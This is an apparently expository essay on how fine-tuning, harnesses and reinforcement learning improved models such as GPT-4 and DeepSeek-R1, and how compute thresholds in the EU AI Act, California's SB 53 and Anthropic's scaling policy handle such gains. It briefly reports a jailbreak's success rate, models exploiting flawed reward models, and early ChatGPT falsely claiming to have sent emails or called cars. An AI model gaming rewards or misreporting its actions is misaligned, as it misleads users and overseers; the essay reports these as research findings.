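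Elo ratings come from chess. On public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the votes determine each model's rating $R$. The ratings then predict how often model A will beat model B:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. By the same formula, GPT-4's 70.2% win rate against GPT-3.5 is a lead of about 150 points, so the later rise was roughly two-thirds as large as the gap between the two generations. The comparison is rough because the prompts and voters were different, but it suggests that a year of updates made people prefer GPT-4's answers much more often.

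How much of the 100-point gain came from refinement depends on which model Patel meant by "the current GPT-4". If he meant a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and METR was right about the new base model, some of the gain may have come from pretraining, which is consistent with Schulman's "most". Schulman was in a better position than almost anyone to know the split, but he ran the team he was crediting and offered no measurements.

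### March against June

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June versions through OpenAI's API. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (asked to reason in steps) | 84.0 | 51.1 |
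| Is this number prime? (not asked to) | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (asked to reason in steps) | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (not asked to) | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as written | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Questions needing several searches, in an agent harness | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |
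| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1. Both math tests require a series of small calculations, and the June version mostly skipped them. On the prime questions, the average response shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, such as "[No]". Without the instruction to reason in steps, the June version was slightly better than the March one at counting happy numbers, so the steep fall on that test came from not following the instruction. On primes, the June version still scored about nine points lower without the instruction.

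Formatting caused the fall in the code result. Each prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and those marks stopped the program from running. When Chen and colleagues removed them, a fall of 42 points became a rise of 18. Formatting also explains the agent result, but there it lowered the March version's score. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in a form that the LangChain harness could read, so the harness returned an error.

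The first version of the paper did not include the corrected code score, and it tested the models only on prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out both problems in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this evidence, neither version could tell whether a number was prime. The March version would list all the possible divisors but not test any of them before answering that none worked.

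Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%. This result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's partly because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could easily recognize those. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30. The decline from March to June was probably smaller than in the headline figures, but the March version had some ability to tell composites from primes that the June version no longer showed.

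Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning affects which of them it displays. In slides from that October, they concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). That distinction is little help to someone whose software has stopped working. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but complained that OpenAI changed its models every few months without release notes.

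Some of the changes look deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions, the share fell from 78% to 31%. An update can do what its developer wanted and still break something customers relied on. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

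### METR's agent tests

METR measured the effect of tuning on a different kind of work, in which a model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions through a harness. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including fixing a faulty server, building a small website, estimating unusual quantities and answering hard science questions with a web browser. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need.

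METR first compared models using the same simple harness, which let them run commands and Python code. The raw GPT-4 base model, given a demonstration in the prompt of how an agent behaves, completed 5% of the tasks. gpt-4-0613 completed 30%, and METR gives the unrounded gain as 26 percentage points. This gain reflects all of OpenAI's tuning up to June 2023, including the months before launch, so it does not isolate the effect of updates after launch.

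Then METR held the model fixed and improved the harness. It switched to OpenAI's own format for conversations and tool use, and added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

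OpenAI's tuning produced about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness. METR warned that it may have exaggerated the gap between the two generations by putting most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents.

Other choices METR made favored finding a large effect from tuning. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a better prompt might well have raised that model's 5% score. It also included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had completed at least one of them, which probably widened the differences among agents of about that ability. The harness test, by contrast, favored finding a small effect. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, without access to the parameters, and it expected that considerable room for improvement remained. It also never tried the better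 harness on the base model, so the eight points measure what a harness adds after tuning, and the division of credit between the two depends on which is added first.

### The case that tuning is mostly style

OpenAI had compared the base and tuned models itself and found almost no difference in their average scores. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams in the technical report, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams rose substantially with tuning, while others fell substantially.

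| Exam (multiple choice) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| AP Biology | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Some of this is noise, since the AMC 12 has only 25 questions and a gain of 12 percentage points is three more correct answers. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. GPT-4's published MMLU score of 86.4%, 16 points above GPT-3.5's, was the score of the base model before tuning.

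OpenAI's method was fair to the base model. Each prompt contained several sample questions with explanations and answers, so even a model that only continues text could follow the pattern. OpenAI left out the essay and short-answer questions because the tuned model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage there. Tuning can also lower a model's scores on tests like these. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by four to eight points, while reinforcement learning left it about the same.

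Two months after the technical report, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing dataset.

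Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. These models were built on different base models from LIMA's, so a better-controlled comparison was with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. People tended to prefer LIMA to that model too. In further tests on a smaller LLaMA model, filtering the examples for quality helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

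LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant, but weaker evidence about where the model's knowledge comes from. It mainly measured which answers people preferred, and for InstructGPT those preferences had not matched academic scores. The test prompts were also not fully independent of the training prompts. One group of authors wrote 200 of the 1,000 training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

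In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) compared how much people liked models' answers with how capable the models were. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap form of distillation that was popular at the time. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. On benchmarks, however, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style much faster than its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from further imitation.

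### Exams, chat and agent tasks

Tuning the same GPT-4 base raised its score by 0.3 points on OpenAI's exams and by about 26 points on METR's tasks. The tuned versions were a few months apart, but that gap is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one short piece of reasoning and a letter, so the base model gains little from assistant training if its prompt includes sample questions. An agent has to produce a usable action dozens of times in a row, notice when a command has failed, and keep to the task instead of drifting into some other plausible text. Small differences in reliability compound over that many steps. In a hypothetical task with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 86% of the time finishes $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%, of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 94% of the time finishes about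 29%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this arithmetic is too simple, but it shows how tuning could greatly improve an agent without changing its exam scores.

On this account, METR's result does not refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the base model may have known how to repair the server all along without behaving like a system that repairs servers. Schulman told Patel about a similar case, in which early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car. Around 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do were enough to correct this, even for abilities the examples never mentioned. The change still mattered, because a base model that completes 5% of its tasks is of little use for getting work done, however much it knows.

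Voters in chat comparisons judge style as well as correctness, and they have few chances to catch an error in a short conversation. A year of user feedback could therefore raise GPT-4's rating by 100 points without a similar gain in its exam scores, and it is impossible to tell from the ranking alone whether the answers improved or voters just liked them more.

The three measures give the most similar results for knowledge, with most of the credit going to pretraining. They are less conclusive about reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes research after LIMA that found much of the difference between base and chat-tuned models in a narrow set of stylistic words, but it reports that the abilities of later reasoning models may be less superficial. GPT-4's tuning in 2023 relied mainly on human demonstrations and preferences, and was not a real test of what much heavier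 training on problems with checkable answers could do.

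## From December 2023: expressing later gains as extra training compute

OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4 added 0.3 points on exams and about 26 points on agent tasks, and later updates added about 100 Elo points in chat. Because these scales differ, we can't tell from the numbers which gain was largest or how any of them compares with a bigger pretraining run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting all such gains into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Their estimates suggest that cheap refinements can match very large increases in training compute on some tasks, which complicates laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

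### How the calculation works

Suppose a developer has trained a model with an amount of compute $C$ and wants to know what a refinement is worth. The calculation has four steps:

1. Test the model without the refinement.
2. Test it again with the refinement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute at which an unrefined model would reach the higher score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

The third step needs a curve that shows how the scores of unrefined models rise with training compute. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, $s$. If the refinement adds $g$ points, then

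$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\,g/s}$$

In an invented example, an unrefined model scores 40 after $10^{24}$ FLOP of training and 50 after $10^{25}$, so tenfold compute adds 10 points. A refinement raises the score of the model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP from 40 to 47. An unrefined model would need about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to score 47, so the refinement is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of $10^{0.7}$, or about five.

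The result is very sensitive to the slope of the curve. If tenfold compute added only 5 points, the same 7-point refinement would count as a 25-fold increase in compute. If it added 2 points, the refinement would count as a 3,000-fold increase. A very high CEG can mean that the refinement works well, or only that more pretraining does little for that task.

Davidson and colleagues seldom had enough data to draw a curve, so they mostly compared pairs of models. If a small model with a refinement beats a larger model without it, the CEG is at least the ratio of their training compute. In 2021, for example, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 as a verifier, which estimated how likely a solution to a school mathematics problem was to be correct. GPT-3 then generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the one the verifier rated highest was used as the answer. This way, a version of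 GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had been fine-tuned to give answers directly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's CEG on these problems is above 26.

### Five classes of refinement

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results and sorted the refinements into five classes. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives. Scaffolding is the part of a harness that organizes the model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of the model. Solution-choice methods generate many answers and pick one. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning. The table gives one estimate from each class.

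| Class | Refinement and task | CEG | Fine-tuning compute (share of pretraining) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which can use a calculator, search engine and calendar, on facts, arithmetic and dates | above 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Examples of step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), on school mathematics | about 9 | none | up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that tries out and revises its code, on short programs | above 10 | none | about 80× |
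| Solution choice | The verifier, on school mathematics | above 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Minerva, a PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, on hard mathematics | above 67 | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the refinements studied had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest share was Minerva's, at 10%.

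Some of these estimates are probably too low. Davidson and colleagues put the fine-tuning of InstructGPT at 0.31% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, but OpenAI's own figures add up to about 1.8%. The estimate for reinforcement learning appears to leave out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in. The survey also excludes human labor. For one improved verifier, people labeled 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. Even with both corrections, the improvements cost far less than a new pretraining run.

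The compute needed to run the refined model can matter more. A verifier that rates 100 solutions multiplies the compute per answer by about 200, because the system has to write each solution and then read it again. A model with 175 billion parameters uses about 29 times as much compute per token as one with 6 billion. The small model with its verifier saves a lot of training compute, but uses roughly seven times as much compute per answer as the large model. That trade is worthwhile for someone who wants to solve a few hard problems, but not for a service with millions of users.

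### Why the estimates vary so much

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their numbers from papers whose authors had chosen the benchmarks, often to show off a new method. When a benchmark offered several valid pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. In two cases, including Toolformer, the paired models also came from different families with different training data. Other errors make the estimates too low, because comparing two models gives only a minimum for the gain. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative in aggregate.

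The CEG of a single refinement also differs greatly between tasks. Toolformer's CEG was above 20 on facts and arithmetic and about 7 on some other questions, but it showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT's CEG was above 3,900 when people rated how well it followed instructions and above 130 on a few other tests, but it showed no gain on many more. More pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, so a refinement with a CEG of 20 on one benchmark improves the model much less overall than 20 times the compute would.

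The estimate for chain of thought also depends heavily on the choice of model. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, where the 62-billion-parameter version gained more from step-by-step reasoning than from growing to 540 billion parameters. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and a better use of the same compute would have made it harder to match. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth it was 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger unrefined model had scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way. These benchmarks also involved less mathematics than those used for PaLM, so the two sets of estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show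 that chain of thought doesn't always give a gain of about ninefold.

Fitted curves can produce even stranger results. The table shows the estimates for Minerva, first with fine-tuning alone and then with majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | 6 |
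| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. PaLM's score on MATH rose slowly with size, so the fitted line reaches Minerva's score only at a size far beyond that of any model Google had trained. The direct comparison, in which the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, shows only that the figure is above 67.

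For some tasks, gains can't sensibly be expressed as extra training compute. Doing so for METR's agent results would require a curve showing how much larger a base model with no assistant training would have to be to match the tuned GPT-4, and nobody has built one. Davidson and colleagues left out several agent systems for this reason.

Given these objections, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. On tasks that suit it, a refinement that uses a few percent of the pretraining compute or less can improve performance as much as training with several times the compute, and occasionally tens of times.

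### Adding the gains together

If refinements were independent, their CEGs would multiply, so three refinements worth tenfold each would be worth a thousandfold together. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from multiplying 30 for supervised fine-tuning by 130 for reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is usually well below the product, because refinements aimed at the same task tend to fix the same mistakes. They could not check this because few studies had reported results for refinements both separately and together.

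AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, was one of the few that did. Its developers made six changes in turn to a model with about a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the changes lowered the score slightly when added, while two others together raised it by 5.6 points, slightly more than the net gain. With all six, a model of about 300 million parameters beat the larger model without them, for a combined CEG of at least 6. That is a geometric average of about 1.35 per change, far below the figures for refinements that other researchers had tested alone.

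Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, a group that does quantitative risk assessments of advanced models, soon tried to extend the survey into a forecast of how fast the total gain from refinements grows. This matters most for models that are openly released or stolen, because other people can keep refining them for years. They produced what they describe as very rough estimates, but mainly concluded that the available data could not support a good forecast. They called for experiments on how well different refinements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of averages across tasks.

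Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more confident in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He divided AI progress into growth in physical compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a chatbot is hobbled if it has to answer a hard mathematics problem without working through it first, and has no tools or long-term memory. He estimated that compute and algorithms had each been adding about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Unhobbling was harder to quantify, but he considered it no less important.

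On Aschenbrenner's figures, a refinement with a CEG between 5 and 30 matches about 8 to 18 months of the other two trends combined. That makes the claim plausible for particular tasks, especially agent work, where even a much larger base model might still only continue text. However, he cited Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 and METR's agent results, so his essay adds little independent evidence about the size of the gains. It is also hard to separate the gains from unhobbling from those due to scale. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, so some of the gains Aschenbrenner credited to unhobbling depended on first training a bigger model.

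### The EU's one-third rule

Davidson and colleagues pointed out that cheap refinements are a problem for any system of regulation that relies on detecting large training runs. Many companies can afford to refine a leading model even though few can afford to pretrain one. A simple way to test a rule is to apply it to a refinement that uses 1% of a model's training compute but improves performance on safety-relevant tasks as much as a tenfold increase in that compute would. Both numbers fall within the survey's range, and a later estimate for reasoning training was also about tenfold.

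The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its total training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its provider, usually the developer, then has extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that its original provider keeps training is still the same model, and the duty to assess its risks continues throughout. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

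Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. For a model of that size, the test refinement would use $2 \times 10^{23}$, while the one-third threshold would be about $6.7 \times 10^{24}$. An outside company could therefore make the model perform like one trained with ten times the compute on the tasks in question and still fall short of the threshold by a factor of 33. None of the fine-tuning in the survey would have crossed the threshold, since even Minerva's took only 10% of the original training compute. The extra reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 would also have stayed below it if another company had done the work. A better harness or longer reasoning uses no training compute.

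The Commission deliberately set a high threshold. It expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. There is a good argument for this approach, since most fine-tuning is harmless and a company can estimate the compute it will use before it starts, but must test the model to learn the effect on dangerous abilities. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike.

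The rule is odder for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. If the model has systemic risk, they compare their own compute with a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. If the original had taken $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a modification using 1% as much compute would exceed that figure. A company that did not know the original's compute would then count as a provider, even though the same modification would fall well under the threshold if it did know.

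A provider can also refine a model that starts below the threshold. Suppose it trained the model with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The test refinement brings the total to $5.05 \times 10^{24}$, so the presumption of systemic risk still does not apply, although the model now performs on the relevant tasks as if the total were $5 \times 10^{25}$. The Commission can still designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute, but that depends on somebody noticing the change. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

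Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving part of its training into a later stage.

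Counting a refinement's compute is different from counting its effect, though. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would reach only $8.08 \times 10^{25}$ after the test refinement and would remain outside the law. A model that started at $9.95 \times 10^{25}$ would come under the law after the same 1% increase, even if the fine-tuning did not improve the model. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections.

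SB 53 deals better with models already above the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. That could cover a refinement that uses little compute but has a large effect. However, the law leaves much of the decision to the developer, since large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they determine when a modification is substantial enough.

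The law is less clear about how it treats an outside company that refines somebody else's frontier model. The compute count includes the original training run, but the definition of a "frontier developer" refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On a natural reading, a company that contributed only the last 1% of the compute is not a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

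### Company safety policies

AI companies' own policies can use broader triggers than a law can. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as more training compute. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two triggers for testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested a new model once it had reached four times the compute of the last one tested, and retested its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning.

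The test refinement would raise raw compute by 1%, too little to set off the first trigger. If the company measured effective compute instead, the increase would depend on which gains the measure included. Ho and colleagues' version covers only pretraining efficiency, so the increase would still be about 1%. A version that included the CEG of refinements would show a tenfold increase, but only on tasks where the refinement helps, and the average over many tasks might be less than fourfold. A limit based on log-perplexity, an idea from 2026, would miss gains from longer reasoning for a similar reason.

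Testing at fixed intervals avoids the measurement problem. Retesting every three months would catch the refinement regardless of its cost or type, although customers might have been using the improved model for most of that time. Anthropic later lengthened the interval. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the revised policy said the company would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment. The post objects that "routinely" sets no deadline, and that a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would be better. The unofficial summary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says a later version has the company publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

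Davidson and colleagues also recommend that evaluators test a model with the best refinements available, and that developers leave a safety buffer by acting before the model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a buffer. Under it, a model passed a task if it succeeded on just 10% of attempts, and met a warning threshold if it passed half the tasks.

The right size for a buffer depends on how much future refinements could add. In the discussion of the rewritten policy, a member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team acknowledged that earlier tests had fallen significantly short of bringing out all a model could do, but argued that the model was too far below the thresholds for this to matter. That argument gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. It also relies on an estimate of the combined gain from refinements, and Eli and Joel found that the data could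 not yet provide one.

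## September 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning produces reasoning models

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4 in 2023 relied mainly on human demonstrations and preferences. In September 2024 the company introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned to use this reasoning productively through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored among the top 500 US students on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. It also reported that o1 exceeded PhD-level accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard questions in physics, biology and chemistry.

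OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. But it didn't describe the algorithm in any detail, and outsiders could only infer that o1 had probably started from GPT-4o. They learned much more about how reasoning models are trained in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1's base model and training method were public, and its training cost eventually became public too.

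### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem whose answer is already known.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A formula compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
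4. The optimizer adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), "policy" being the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts as

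$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
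| Six wrong | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt scores the same as the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time, which is one reason the quality of the base model matters so much.

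For the fourth step, the optimizer tries to increase the group's average of this quantity:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the benefit of pushing this ratio beyond a set range, so one lucky attempt can't change the model too much in a single update. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, like the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model move a long way from its starting point.

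PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. A longer version of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons for dropping this network. It takes a lot of memory and compute, and the final reward is especially hard to predict during long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO at its default settings did much worse than GRPO, though careful tuning nearly closed the gap.

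### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first applied this method to V3-Base, its base model from December 2024, without any supervised fine-tuning, to produce R1-Zero. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training gave equal weight to rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The reasoning problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct.

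R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easier problems reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

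The answers also became steadily longer, with reasoning that ran from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although nobody had told the model to write more. Training favored longer attempts because they were correct more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, which Guo and colleagues read as a sign that the model was learning to reconsider its work. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

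*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data for V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, included a large amount of mathematical reasoning and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this data explained R1-Zero's reasoning ability, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method therefore works without examples from earlier reasoning models, although researchers still dispute whether it creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

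R1-Zero was difficult to use because it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows the score after each stage.

| Stage of R1 | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on thousands of cleaned-up examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
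| SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The examples for the first stage came from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which people and other models then rewrote in a more natural style. Training the base model to imitate a few thousand of them raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0, about two-thirds of the way to R1's final score. R1-Zero had developed its reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, but another model could then gain much of that ability through imitation, which took less compute.

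The last stage mostly improved chat. DeepSeek had to use learned reward models for general requests, but it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had seen models exploit flaws in such rewards. In one run, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### What it cost

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, alongside the *Nature* version of the paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, R1 took 41,000, and creating the data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total was $294,000. The base model cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. People who quote $294,000 as the price of building R1 from scratch leave out that expense.

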